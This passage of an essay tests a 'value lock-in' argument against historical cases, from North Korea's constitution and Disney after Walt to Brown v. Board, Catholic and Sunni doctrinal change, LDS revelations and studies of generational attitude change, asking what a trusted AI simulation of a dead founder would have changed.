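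The new constitution also removes most references to the founder. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim’s Rule* (2026) notes that the preamble no longer praises the achievements of Kim Il Sung or Kim Jong Il and now requires officials to organise all state affairs according to the present leader's ideas and intentions. In the translation by Pyongyang Examiner (2026), *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*, the preamble does not mention an eternal president but still names "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" as the state's guiding principle. IANS's *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader* (2026) reports similar cuts in the ruling party's charter, which a South Korean institute released in September 2026.

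A goal that every North Korean had to profess therefore outlived Kim Il Sung by 29 years, then disappeared when Kim Jong Un changed his mind. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) argues that Kim Jong Un used the amendments to free himself from the ideological constraints of his predecessors' legacies. Any constraint they placed on him didn't last very long. Everyone had to obey the creed except the person entitled to interpret it, and no independent body could object on the founder's behalf, the way the Inca panaqas reportedly objected to Huáscar.

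Timing may have mattered too. Kim Jong Un came to power in 2011, in his twenties, with little claim to rule beyond his descent. Two years later his government revised the Ten Principles to add his father's name to the ideology. He didn't openly reject reunification, which his father and grandfather had both stood for, until he had been in power for twelve years. This would fit a pattern in which heirs rely on a canon while their position is weak and edit it once they feel secure, although one dynasty isn't enough to establish that pattern. A simpler explanation is that the South had become so much richer that any peaceful unification would probably have ended the Kims' rule, so reunification may have stopped guiding policy long before the constitution dropped it.

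Kim Jong Un kept his grandfather's system of unconditional obedience to the leader, which he needs. He had to drop his grandfather's instruction on reunification in his own name, but if he had controlled a simulated Kim Il Sung, he could have had it withdraw the instruction. A simulation could preserve values that the heirs dislike only if someone else controlled it.

Kim may nevertheless expect people to obey his own instructions after he dies. King reports that the new constitution requires the military to fire a nuclear-armed missile if Kim is assassinated.

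### What Walt would have done

No law obliged anyone at the Walt Disney Company to obey Walt Disney after he died in December 1966. The best-known account of his continuing influence there comes from Tim Cook, who succeeded Steve Jobs at Apple in 2011. In an interview that Longreads excerpts, Cook recalls Jobs telling him that people at Disney kept asking what Walt would have done, and that "the business was paralyzed". Jobs did not want the same to happen at Apple. The Benton Institute's *Steve Jobs Told Cook ‘Just Do What’s Right’* reports that Cook told employees at a memorial in October 2011 that Jobs had advised him, and all of them, never to ask what Jobs would do and to do what was right.

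Cook heard the advice first-hand, and his account has hardly changed in fifteen years, but it is much weaker evidence about Disney. Jobs was eleven when Walt died, and Fortune (2026) traces the lesson to Jobs's work with Disney decades later, when he owned the animation studio Pixar. He must therefore have been repeating what others told him or what he had read. He was also using the story to make a point, and might well have simplified it.

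The company's record gives the story some support. For years after 1966 its managers kept mostly to the family films and theme parks that Walt had known, and its film business declined. In 1984, after an outside investor tried to take the company over, the board replaced the chief executive, Walt's son-in-law Ron Miller, with Michael Eisner from Paramount. But the studio had lost an exceptional producer, and its films might have got worse even if no one had asked what he would have wanted. The managers also departed from Walt's approach when it suited them. He had planned Epcot as a working city with some 20,000 residents, and in 1982 they opened it as a theme park. Miller had also started a label for films aimed at adults, months before he lost his job.

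The managers Jobs described were paralyzed because they wanted to follow Walt Disney's wishes but didn't know what they were, so the company was slow to decide anything after 1966. They could have gotten an answer from a simulation of Walt. A company with a simulated founder might therefore decide quickly but keep deciding the same way.

Jobs's advice is an instruction from a dead founder, and Apple has followed it. Within six months of his death Cook announced a dividend, although Jobs had long preferred to keep the company's cash. Cook said the advice "lifted a huge burden" from him, Benzinga reports. In 2026, as he prepared to step down, he gave similar advice to his successor, John Ternus, according to Entrepreneur. He also told Ternus never to forget the company's "North Star", which for Cook is making the best products in the world. Jobs would have recognised that value, and Cook could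 pass it on without claiming to know what Jobs would have thought of any particular product. But it is vague enough to fit nearly any decision, so it is hard to say how much it constrains anyone.

### Surviving names and surviving values

People can easily overestimate how much of a dead authority survives, because they use the same name for the person's texts, institution and commitments, which can last for very different lengths of time. Mao's portrait still hangs over Tiananmen Square, and the Party still prints his works and governs China, but his commitment to collective farming and permanent class struggle has not survived. Kim Il Sung's name remains in North Korea's constitution, but his heirs have rewritten the texts around it. Walt Disney planned Epcot as a city, but his company used the name for a theme park.

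A founder's values can also survive without anyone invoking the founder. Many Apple employees who care about how a product feels to use are too young to have worked for Jobs, and would probably care just as much if nobody mentioned him. Historians find this kind of influence much harder to trace than portraits and constitutions, so a founder's visible influence is a poor measure of how much their values still guide decisions.

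Value lock-in depends directly only on whether values survive. A name, a text or an institution matters if it helps keep a value in force, but each can also help people discard one. The prestige of Mao's name, for example, helped the Party abandon his policies without a crisis. To test whether a simulated founder had preserved any values, one would need to look at decisions in which the founder's known values conflicted with the interests of the people in charge. If an institution constantly praises its founder but always does what its present leaders prefer, the founder's values probably have little influence on it.

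The choice of cases is a further difficulty, because people remember the Incas, Mao and the Kims partly for authority that outlasted them. Anyone who studies only such cases will tend to mistake a feature they share for the reason their authority lasted. For example, Lenin, Mao and Kim Il Sung all lie preserved in mausoleums, but the evidence that displaying a leader's body helps to preserve his authority looks much weaker when other embalmed leaders are included. The Soviet Union also embalmed Stalin, then buried him in 1961, eight years after his death. Czechoslovakia displayed its first communist president, Klement Gottwald, from 1953 and cremated him in 1962. Bulgaria displayed Georgi Dimitrov from 1949 until 1990.

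Most founders whose followers lost interest within a year left no mausoleum or literature, so nobody knows how many there were. These four cases can therefore show how a dead leader's authority persists, but not how often it does. They also can't show that the most visible methods are the most effective. Huáscar, Deng and Kim Jong Un are in the record because they challenged what a dead man had left behind. Where a dead founder's values seemed so natural that no one thought of challenging them, chroniclers would have had no dispute to record.

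## How doctrines changed while their founding texts stayed fixed

Courts and religions seldom alter their founding texts, yet their doctrines have changed enormously. The third premise of the lock-in argument is that this happened largely because dead authorities could not answer questions. One way to test the premise is to ask whether actual changes in doctrine would still have happened if people had had a faithful simulation of the author and trusted it. Perhaps nobody will ever build such a simulation of a seventh-century prophet, but assuming one exists makes it possible to examine the effect of the author's silence without first settling whether a simulation could be faithful.

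### Segregated schools and the framers of 1868

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1868, guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court let Louisiana segregate railway passengers, and courts came to accept segregation as long as each race had equal facilities. In December 1952 the Court heard five cases in which Black families challenged segregated schools. It would normally have decided them by the following summer, but according to vLex's *Brown v. Board of Education*, the justices seem to have been divided, and they asked for a second round of argument.

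In its order in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court asked the lawyers roughly what one would ask a simulated framer. The justices asked whether the Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment, and the states that ratified it, had understood that it would abolish segregation in public schools. If not, they asked whether the framers had expected later Congresses or courts to be able to abolish it. The families' lawyers, who included Thurgood Marshall, replied in November. In *Brown v. Board of Education Brief for Appellants*, Boulware, Carter and colleagues (1953) noted that some of the questions had required extensive research into the amendment's history.

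In *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* (May 1954), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously struck down school segregation. Chief Justice Earl Warren called the history of the Fourteenth Amendment "inconclusive" at best. The amendment's keenest supporters had wanted to remove every legal distinction between citizens, and its opponents had wanted it to do as little as possible, but nobody could determine what the other legislators had intended. The framers had also said little about schools. In 1868, when the amendment was ratified, the South had hardly any public schools, and in many Northern states the school term lasted only three months a year.

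Warren then wrote that the Court "cannot turn the clock back to 1868" and had to consider education as it was in 1954, when it was compulsory and few children could succeed without it. He cited psychological research on how segregation makes Black children feel inferior, and concluded that separate schools are "inherently unequal". In *The Original Understanding and the Segregation Decision* (1955), Alexander Bickel compared Warren to a commander in mid-advance who "had no further thought for the rear", because the history mattered so little to this reasoning.

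Bickel had studied the same records as a clerk at the Court. He thought the framers had not meant to end school segregation, but had chosen wording broad enough for later generations to use against it. Another legal scholar, Michael McConnell, argued in 1995 that congressional votes in the 1870s point to the opposite conclusion.

If the justices had questioned a trusted simulation of that Congress, and it had confirmed that the framers expected segregated schools to continue, Warren could no longer have called the history inconclusive. He would have had to write, in an opinion that Southern politicians were certain to attack, that the framers' expectations did not bind the Court, and he might have lost one or two colleagues' votes. Of the changes considered here, *Brown* offers the strongest support for the third premise.

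Even so, silence may have affected the wording of the opinion more than the result. On the same day, the Court struck down segregated schools in Washington, D.C., in *Bolling v. Sharpe*. The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee applies only to states, so Warren relied on the Fifth Amendment, which dates from 1791, when most states still allowed slavery. Nobody could have thought its framers wanted integrated schools, and Warren did not discuss what they wanted. Justices willing to rule that way would probably have reached the same result even if a simulated Congress had opposed it. The simulation might even have helped them if it had said, in answer to their other question, that later courts were free to decide.

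### A heavenly voice that lost the argument

In a famous story in the Babylonian Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, the authority does answer and still loses. Around the end of the first century, some rabbis disagree about whether an oven made of separate tiles with sand between them is ritually clean. In the translation in COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Bava Mezia 59a-b*, Rabbi Eliezer declares this "oven of Akhnai" clean and the other sages declare it unclean. He brings "every imaginable argument", but they accept none.

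Eliezer then calls for signs. Sefaria's *Achnai’s Oven and “It is not in the heavens!”* recounts that a tree uproots itself, water flows backwards, and finally a divine voice takes his side. Rabbi Joshua replies, quoting Deuteronomy, that the Torah "is not in heaven". A later rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that judges should follow the majority. Another rabbi meets the prophet Elijah and asks how God reacted. Elijah says that God laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

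This is the strongest case against the third premise. The sages never doubt that the voice is genuine, so it is more authoritative than any simulation, but their rules still leave the decision to the majority. A simulated founder who addressed such an assembly could at most persuade some of its members.

But this is only a story, and rabbis told it in support of their own authority. It shows that a community could hold this principle, but not that people who really thought God had spoken would vote against him. Elsewhere the Talmud tells of a heavenly voice that settled a long dispute between the rabbinic schools of Hillel and Shammai, and in that case later rabbis followed it. The majority principle also depends on a selective quotation of Exodus 23:2, which in full warns people not to follow a majority into wrongdoing. God is amused in the story, but a different author might have insisted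 on the rest of the verse.

The majority's victory also did harm. In My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, the sages ostracise Eliezer, and his tears and prayers cause the crops to fail and kill Rabban Gamliel, the head of their assembly. In the translation in Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, Eliezer's wife, who is Gamliel's sister, says that the gates of heaven never close to victims of verbal mistreatment. The Talmud scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein takes this to mean that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for wounding people. A minority backed by a simulation of its founder would probably not drop the matter after losing a vote, and the majority might be just as tempted to drive it out.

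### Usury and religious freedom in Catholic teaching

The Catholic Church has changed its moral teaching both by gradual reinterpretation and by an open vote. According to Noonan's *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), the Church taught from about 1150 to 1550 that seeking any profit on a loan was usury, a mortal sin. One general council declared that anyone who stubbornly denied this should be punished as a heretic. Catholics now earn interest on their savings without considering it sinful.

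The Church never repealed its rule against usury. Theologians instead allowed people to profit from arrangements that did not count as loans. In the "triple contract", for example, an investor became a merchant's partner, paid the merchant to insure the capital, and sold him the uncertain profits for a smaller fixed sum. Each of the three contracts was lawful by itself, but together they gave the investor a fixed return, much like a loan at interest. As Europe grew more commercial, theologians judged new arrangements by comparing them with ones they had already accepted. They also listened to bankers who seemed otherwise decent Christians and thought more about what a lender gives up by lending.

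They also reread the words of Jesus, "Lend freely, hoping nothing thereby". Pope Urban III had treated these words as a command in the 1180s. Domingo de Soto, a sixteenth-century Spanish theologian, challenged that reading, and the Church came to regard the words as an ideal to encourage. Noonan points out that the old rule arguably still stands, because a lender needs a just claim to any profit, but everyone now assumes that lenders have one.

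A simulation could easily obstruct this sort of change, because doctrines change in small steps that each depend on how an old principle applies to a new case. If a simulated Thomas Aquinas had called the triple contract usury in disguise when merchants first proposed it, later theologians could not have used the contract as a precedent. But such a ruling might not have stopped them altogether. In 1586 a living pope, Sixtus V, condemned contracts that guaranteed investors both their capital and a fixed return, but theologians read his decree so narrowly that the triple contract survived.

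The Church changed its doctrine on religious freedom more openly. According to Noonan, popes and theologians unanimously denied for over 1,200 years that heretics had any right to religious freedom. Aquinas reasoned that since rulers put forgers to death for debasing the currency, they could do the same to people who falsified the faith. By the nineteenth century the Church accepted toleration as a lesser evil, but it still taught that an ideal state would enforce orthodoxy. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared religious freedom a right of every human being and said that Jesus and the apostles had taught respect for it. Noonan attributes the change largely to the experience of centuries of persecution, the relative success of religious freedom in America, and the dictatorships of the twentieth century.

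The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre told the council that this was "a new law" that the Church had condemned many times and that came from "Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau". He cited Pius IX and Leo XIII, popes of the previous century whose statements on the subject were clear. The bishops approved the declaration by 2,308 votes to 70.

Its defenders could turn to a theory that John Henry Newman had worked out in the 1840s, when he was an Anglican about to become a Catholic. Newman accepted that the Church's doctrines had changed but held that legitimate changes draw out what was already in the original revelation. He compared them to a child's beliefs maturing in adulthood and to a poem that contains more than the poet consciously intended. He wrote that a true development "corroborates, not corrects" the earlier body of thought.

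The declaration seems to fail that test, since a right to religious freedom does not corroborate the burning of heretics. Noonan concedes this but thinks the theory can be adapted, because Newman also described development as a "warfare of ideas" in which a leading idea displaces earlier views that prove incompatible with it. According to First Things' *Development or Reversal?*, Noonan later wrote a book that treats many such changes as reversals. *Christian Moral Principles*, a work of Catholic moral theology, takes the stricter position that simply contradicting an earlier teaching does not develop it. Lefebvre appears to have been right that the council contradicted earlier popes, but it doesn't follow that the council was wrong about religious freedom.

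A simulated Pius IX would have told the bishops little that they could not already read. A general council acting with the living pope had the authority to overrule him whether or not he could object. The simulation would have done more damage to the bishops' claim that they were developing his teaching, just as a simulated poet might deny a critic's claim that a poem means more than its author realised. In 1988 Lefebvre consecrated four bishops against the pope's orders, and Rome declared him excommunicated. If Catholics had trusted a simulated Pius IX that sided with him, many more might have followed him.

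### Independent reasoning in Sunni law

Sunni Muslims have no pope or general council, and they believe that revelation ended with Muhammad, who died in 632. Jurists have therefore had to work out God's law for new cases, an effort they call *ijtihad*. *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* (Hallaq 1984) describes how it works. A jurist first looks for a ruling, or at least a similar case, in the works of respected predecessors. If he finds neither, he searches the Quran, the record of Muhammad's words and deeds, and the points jurists agree on for a ruling with the same underlying cause, then extends it to the new case by analogy. For example, the Quran forbids wine, and many jurists reasoned that this was because wine intoxicates, so they forbade other intoxicants too.

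Western scholars long believed that ijtihad, or independent legal reasoning, ended around the year 900. In Joseph Schacht's standard account, jurists of every school came to feel that their predecessors had settled all the essential questions, and agreed that from then on nobody was qualified to reason independently. If Schacht was right, jurists froze a body of law by deferring to their dead predecessors, even without simulations of them.

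Hallaq examined the legal literature and rejected this account. He found no mention of a closed gate before about 1100, and he argued that jurists capable of ijtihad existed at nearly all times. Because jurists disagreed about whether ijtihad had ended, they never reached a consensus to end it. The qualifications were also possible to meet. Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) required a jurist to know the roughly 500 Quranic verses that concern law, but not to memorize them, and he allowed a less learned jurist to practise in a single area such as family law. A jurist who made a mistake could still expect a reward in heaven, half as large as for a sound ruling. Sunnis excluded the Zahiri school, which rejected analogy.

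Some Muslim scholars have been less positive about the same centuries. Al 'Alwani, who chaired the Fiqh Council of North America, wrote that mere imitation replaced true ijtihad and that study shrank to a few textbooks, commentaries on them, and commentaries on the commentaries. Both accounts may be partly right. *Was the Gate of Ijtihad Closed?* (2001), a later publication of Hallaq's study, says that belief in the closure did spread from the sixteenth century, but that jurists kept practising ijtihad under other names. If so, the law could keep changing while the official doctrine was rigid.

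Ijtihad may not depend entirely on Muhammad's silence. A trusted simulation of him would leave little need for analogy, but Sunni jurists would have good grounds for refusing to consult one, quite apart from the offence it would cause. They accept a report about Muhammad only if reliable people passed it down, and nobody passed down a simulation's new answers. Dreams raised a similar problem. According to a well-known tradition, anyone who sees the Prophet in a dream has truly seen him, yet al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, held that nobody could establish a rule of law from what the Prophet said in a dream.

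A simulation of a great jurist would be less offensive and perhaps more disruptive. *Taqlid and Ijtihad* (1991) mentions people who thought that the law left by the Four Imams, the founders of the main Sunni schools, made further ijtihad unnecessary. A simulation of al-Shafi'i, one of the four, could rule on cases that the real man never saw, and his followers might prefer its rulings to those of a living jurist. They could also ask it whether a supposedly traditional ruling was really his, which would make it harder to practise ijtihad under other names. The simulation's makers would have to decide whether to base it on his earlier or later opinions, because he revised many of them after moving from Iraq to Egypt.

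### Living prophets and dead ones

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, often called the Mormon church, ranks living authorities above dead ones more explicitly than the Catholic Church does. It regards its president as a prophet who can receive new revelations. In *Fourteen Fundamentals in Following the Prophet*, Benson (1980), who later became president, told students that a living prophet matters more than a dead one, and more than scripture. He warned them against anyone who "would pit the dead prophets against the living prophets".

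The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints had practised polygamy since the 1840s, when its founder, Joseph Smith, received a revelation about it. In September 1886 its third president, John Taylor, who was hiding from federal officials, wrote out another revelation in which God declares, "I have not revoked this law, nor will I". Taylor died the next year. In 1890, after Congress had outlawed polygamy, his successor, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would submit to the law. The church's *Official Declaration 1* includes the motion by which members accepted this as "authoritative and binding". Some thought he had simply given in to pressure. A year later Woodruff said that God had shown him what would happen if the practice continued, including the imprisonment of many men and an end to ordinances in the temples.

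Taylor's text survived in his family and became central to the fundamentalists who kept practising polygamy. In June 1933 the church's leaders denied that it existed. The historian Benjamin Park writes in Religion News Service's *The LDS historical department just published an 1886 polygamy revelation* (2025) that the church received the original within a month and kept it out of sight until June 2025, when it appeared in the church's online catalogue. In KUER's *Mormon Fundamentalists felt ‘gaslit’ before 1886 polygamy revelation was acknowledged* (2025), the church said the text had never been authoritative because nobody had presented it to the leadership or members. Brian Hales accepts that the text is genuine but argues that it did not require polygamy to continue, according to Mormonr's *John Taylor's 1886 Revelation*.

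Taylor had therefore answered the question four years before Woodruff faced it, and Woodruff reached the opposite answer. A simulated Taylor would probably not have stopped him. But the church's leaders hid the document for 92 years, which they would have had little reason to do if a dead prophet's opinion had no influence. A member who spoke to KUER estimated that the fundamentalist community has about 100,000 people. It might have attracted many more if a simulated Taylor had seemed able to answer Woodruff's arguments.

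The 1978 change suggests that a founder's silence can also protect a doctrine. Until then the church refused to ordain Black men to its priesthood, which was open to other male members. In *Race, the Priesthood, and Temples*, Reeve (2016) finds no evidence that Joseph Smith imposed such a restriction. At least two Black men received the priesthood in the church's first two decades, and one of them, Elijah Able, said that Smith had approved. Smith's successor, Brigham Young, announced the ban in 1852 and made clear that he was the first of the church's prophets to do so, according to the University of Utah's *Brigham Young articulates a racial priesthood restriction, February 5, 1852*.

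Later leaders lost track of this. In 1908 President Joseph F. Smith, the founder's nephew, recalled that his uncle had declared Able's ordination void, although he himself had earlier defended it as valid. By 1949 the leadership was claiming that the ban went back to the church's founding. David O. McKay, who became president in 1951, pushed for reform on racial matters but was convinced that only a revelation could lift the ban. One of his counsellors, Hugh B. Brown, argued that ending the ban didn't require a revelation because none had started it, but McKay's view prevailed.

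McKay's eventual successor, Spencer W. Kimball, announced the revelation in June 1978. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Official Declaration 2* (1978) records that his two counsellors, the apostles and the other senior leaders approved it in turn, and that members then voted unanimously to accept it. Two months after the announcement, McConkie, an apostle who had defended the ban, told religious educators in *All Are Alike unto God* (1978) to "forget everything that I have said", or that Brigham Young had said, contrary to the new revelation.

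A faithful simulation of Joseph Smith might have resolved McKay's difficulty by showing him that the founder had approved of Able's ordination. But the leaders of 1908 would have controlled any simulation built then, and if it had drawn on Joseph F. Smith's recollections, it would have confirmed his mistake in the founder's voice.

### Which changes needed silence

The mechanisms behind these changes differ in how far they depend on an authority who cannot reply:

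| How people changed the doctrine | Did it need silence? | Likely effect of a trusted simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one meaning of an ambiguous text | Yes | Makes the other meanings hard to defend |
| Arguing that the text was meant for conditions that have gone | Mostly | A frozen version may object, and an informed one may agree |
| Quoting some passages and leaving out others | Yes | Can restore what the quotation omits |
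| Voting by majority | No | May sway some votes |
| Ruling by a living office with higher rank | No | Gives dissenters an ally |
| Amending the text | No | Gives opponents of the amendment an ally |

Americans abolished slavery in 1865 through the Thirteenth Amendment, which they could adopt without claiming that Madison would have agreed.

People combine the mechanisms, and leaders who could overrule a dead authority often prefer to say they are interpreting him. The Second Vatican Council had the votes to overrule Pius IX but traced religious freedom back to the apostles, and Deng quoted Mao in arguing against him. Open reversals unsettle believers, who, as Noonan observes, wonder what else can change and how an act that once led to hell can now be innocent. An authority's silence helps leaders avoid some of this embarrassment, even when they could make the change without it. The third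 premise therefore seems too strong as a general claim, though silence has often made change easier.

Catholic teaching on marriage suggests that a clear answer from an authority can slow change without preventing it. Jesus forbade people to separate what God has joined, and nearly two thousand years later the Church still does not allow most divorced Catholics to remarry while their former spouse is alive. But it has widened the exceptions, as Noonan shows. Saint Paul let converts remarry if an unbelieving spouse deserted them. In 1585 Gregory XIII extended this to enslaved Africans whose captors had separated them from their spouses. In 1924 Pius XI dissolved the marriage of an unbaptised man in Montana so that he could marry a Catholic. A simulation that ruled on each proposed exception might have slowed the change further.

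Simulations would matter most to institutions that change by interpretation and have nobody entitled to overrule the author. Examples include the Sunni schools, many Protestant churches, and present-day Orthodox Judaism, which no longer has an assembly whose vote binds all Jews. But such institutions also have nobody who could make one simulation official, so a simulation would have to win followers community by community, against any rivals. A constitutional court lacks this protection. Five of the nine US Supreme Court justices could decide to treat a simulation as the best evidence of what the framers meant. Lower courts would have to follow them, and unless the justices changed their minds, opponents would need a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must approve.

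## How succession, rivalry and law have limited dead authorities

Institutions can abandon a founder's values without reinterpreting the founder's words. The next leader may want something different, members may leave, or a judge may decide that a dead donor's instructions no longer work. A simulated founder would hinder some of these changes much more than others.

### What happens to a scientific field when its star dies

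The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested a version of this idea in the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent researchers who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared these researchers' subfields with similar subfields whose eminent researchers were still alive.

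One of the 452 was Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist in San Francisco. In 1998 his laboratory published a paper in *Science* on how budding yeast forms spores. An algorithm that compares the wording and subject keywords of papers found 72 closely related articles, which Azoulay and colleagues treated as one subfield. For comparison, they looked for papers from the same journal and year that had about as many authors and citations and a living star of similar age as senior author. One match was a paper on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. Repeating this procedure gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not.

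The two groups followed similar paths until the deaths. Afterwards, relative to the comparison group, the star's former co-authors published 20.7% less in the subfield and everyone else published 8.6% more. Within five years, the additional work by other scientists had made up for the co-authors' decline. The number of papers by non-collaborators that reached the most-cited 1% in biomedicine rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They applied newer ideas from elsewhere to its usual problems, and generally did not overturn the star's beliefs.

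Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders. Consistent with this, outsiders' output rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, compared with less than 4% for the others.

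Whether a simulated star would also keep outsiders away depends on what the outsiders had feared. An AI that assessed manuscripts in the star's manner might deter those who expected harsh reviews almost as well as the star did, but an AI that answered questions in the star's voice would do little to deter those who expected the star to beat them to the next discovery. The star's former collaborators would be the most likely to build a simulation, though some of them can already protect a field without one. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star's death, outsiders' output rose by about 14% where relatively few of the star's co-authors sat on grant panels and did not rise where more did, although the second estimate is imprecise. A simulation would probably restore only part of the deterrent, because scientists can challenge an authority with an experiment. Members of a church usually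 can't, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results even to other sciences.

### Dictators who die in office

Forethought cites two claims about dictators that seem to conflict. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, estimates that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

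Both can be right. Many dictators lose power to coups or revolts long before they would die of old age, which keeps Sandberg's average low. But Lenin, Stalin, Brezhnev and Mao all died in office, and regimes that secure are also the most able to preserve a doctrine. Less than three years after Stalin's death, his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him to a Party congress. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 after three elderly leaders had died within 28 months. An average for all dictators is a poor guide to how much ideology changes when leaders like these die.

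Succession seems to change policies more easily than it changes regimes. *When Dictators Die* finds that most leadership changes give a dictatorship's opponents an opportunity, but a death in office does not, because the system the leader built usually survives. For example, the Chinese Communist Party has outlived Mao by half a century while giving up much of what he wanted. This is evidence against expecting democracy when a dictator dies, but not against Caplan's claim about ideology.

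Rivals could still use a simulated dictator against his successor. In 1957 Vyacheslav Molotov and other old associates of Stalin tried to depose Khrushchev and failed. A simulated Stalin that condemned Khrushchev might have won them some support, but Khrushchev had the backing of the army and most of the Central Committee.

Elections and term limits replace leaders before they die. According to Nyrup, in *The Case Against Eternal Life*, the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. A simulation of a former president could campaign for the old policies but could not stop the new president from taking office.

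### How much change comes from new generations

Ordinary members' values matter too, because leaders need followers and usually come from among them. A population's attitudes can change because people change their minds or because younger people with different views replace those who die. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tried to separate the two processes using a survey in which the same Americans answered the same questions three times, two years apart. If people who gave a new answer the second time had changed their minds, most should have repeated it the third time. If they had only wavered or misread the question, about half should have gone back to their first answer.

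Between the first two surveys, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer on whether abortion should be legal after a rape. If none of these changes had been lasting, about 129 people would have given the new answer again in the next survey. 147 did, about 18 more than expected, so fewer than 1% of people showed signs of a lasting change. Of the 183 questions and scales that Kiley and Vaisey examined, about 40% showed no evidence of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of people. Some attitudes, including whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, showed lasting change only among those aged 30 or under.

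Gay rights were an exception, with signs of lasting change on all six questions about them. Support for legal marijuana also grew greatly in those years, but few individuals changed their minds, and Kiley and Vaisey attribute most of the growth to younger generations replacing older ones.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, followed one opinion for much longer. The share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. They estimated how many percentage points each process contributed:

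| Period | Change within generations | Younger generations replacing older ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, change within generations accounts for 57.9% of the increase and replacement for 37.0%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the method fits straight lines to the data. Until 1991 the two processes cancelled out, because each generation grew less accepting as it aged. Then people of all ages began to become more accepting, as more gay people came out and the public debate moved from sin to civil rights.

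New generations do not always bring new values. *Sexual morality*, an analysis of the same survey, shows that almost all Americans still think adultery is wrong, as they did more than fifty years ago, although most adults from that time have died. It also shows that opposition to same-sex relations has risen slightly since 2020. A founder's values can therefore last without a simulation if each generation learns them.

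Newer research gives changes in adults' attitudes a somewhat larger role. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that people commonly change, but usually only a little. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running surveys and allows that events such as marriage or parenthood may alter attitudes formed in youth. Public events can also affect young people more than older people. Keskintürk's *Generational Imprints* (2025) reports that after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, white Americans' attitudes to law enforcement changed most in the younger age groups.

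If most people settle their values early, a simulated founder would do the most to preserve old values by talking to children. Children in religious communities learned the founder's teachings from parents and teachers, who also passed on their own doubts and adjustments. A child who had asked the simulated founder about friendship, sex and death since the age of six might absorb the original values more directly. Panasonic's employees, by contrast, first meet the simulated Matsushita as adults. But unless the community was isolated, some of the child's friends would disagree with the founder. The rapid change in attitudes to gay rights suggests that knowing the people a doctrine condemns can outweigh much early teaching.

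### Leaving, splitting and competing

Members who can't change an institution may leave it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described leaving and complaining as the two main ways people respond to an organisation in decline. Leaving puts pressure on leaders who need members, customers or donations, but it can also remove the people who would have complained most effectively. A church that drives out its reformers may therefore shrink while holding its remaining members more strictly to its founder's values.

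Christian Science is an example of a rigid institution that people were free to leave. Its founder, Mary Baker Eddy, replaced sermons with readings from the Bible and her own book. She also wrote a manual of church rules that nobody could amend without her written consent, and she died in 1910 without removing that condition. The federal religious census counted about 269,000 American members in 1936, and the sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that 106,000 remained in 1990. Better medicine probably did more than the manual to make a religion of healing through prayer less attractive, but the church could not easily change its rules in response.

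Here the founder's silence prevented change, the opposite of what the third premise of the lock-in argument predicts. A simulated Eddy could give the missing consent. If members accepted that consent as hers, the church would become more flexible, but whoever controlled the simulation could then rewrite the manual.

Strict institutions can survive competition. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in 1994 that strict churches can be strong because their demands keep out people who would enjoy the community without contributing to it. A simulated founder who enforced demanding rules might therefore help a church grow. Companies have less room to be strict in this way, since few customers will pay more for a worse product to honor a dead founder's preferences.

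Simulations could also make it easier for groups to split. A breakaway group has usually had to leave behind the founder's headquarters, archive and recognised interpreters. If it could take a copy of the simulation, members might leave sooner, and a dispute that would once have forced a compromise might produce two rival groups. Both would still obey versions of the same founder, so their rivalry would put less pressure on the values they shared.

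Rivals matter even when nobody leaves. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were "richer and happier". A simulated Lenin could not have hidden that comparison for long unless the state also controlled what people knew about the outside world. But as Forethought observes, outside pressure would disappear if the world were highly unified, for example under a single government. People could not leave such a government or compare it with a better one. Smaller institutions can also survive without satisfying anybody if they have a monopoly or a big enough endowment. Laws have been the main limit on endowments.

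### What the law lets the dead control

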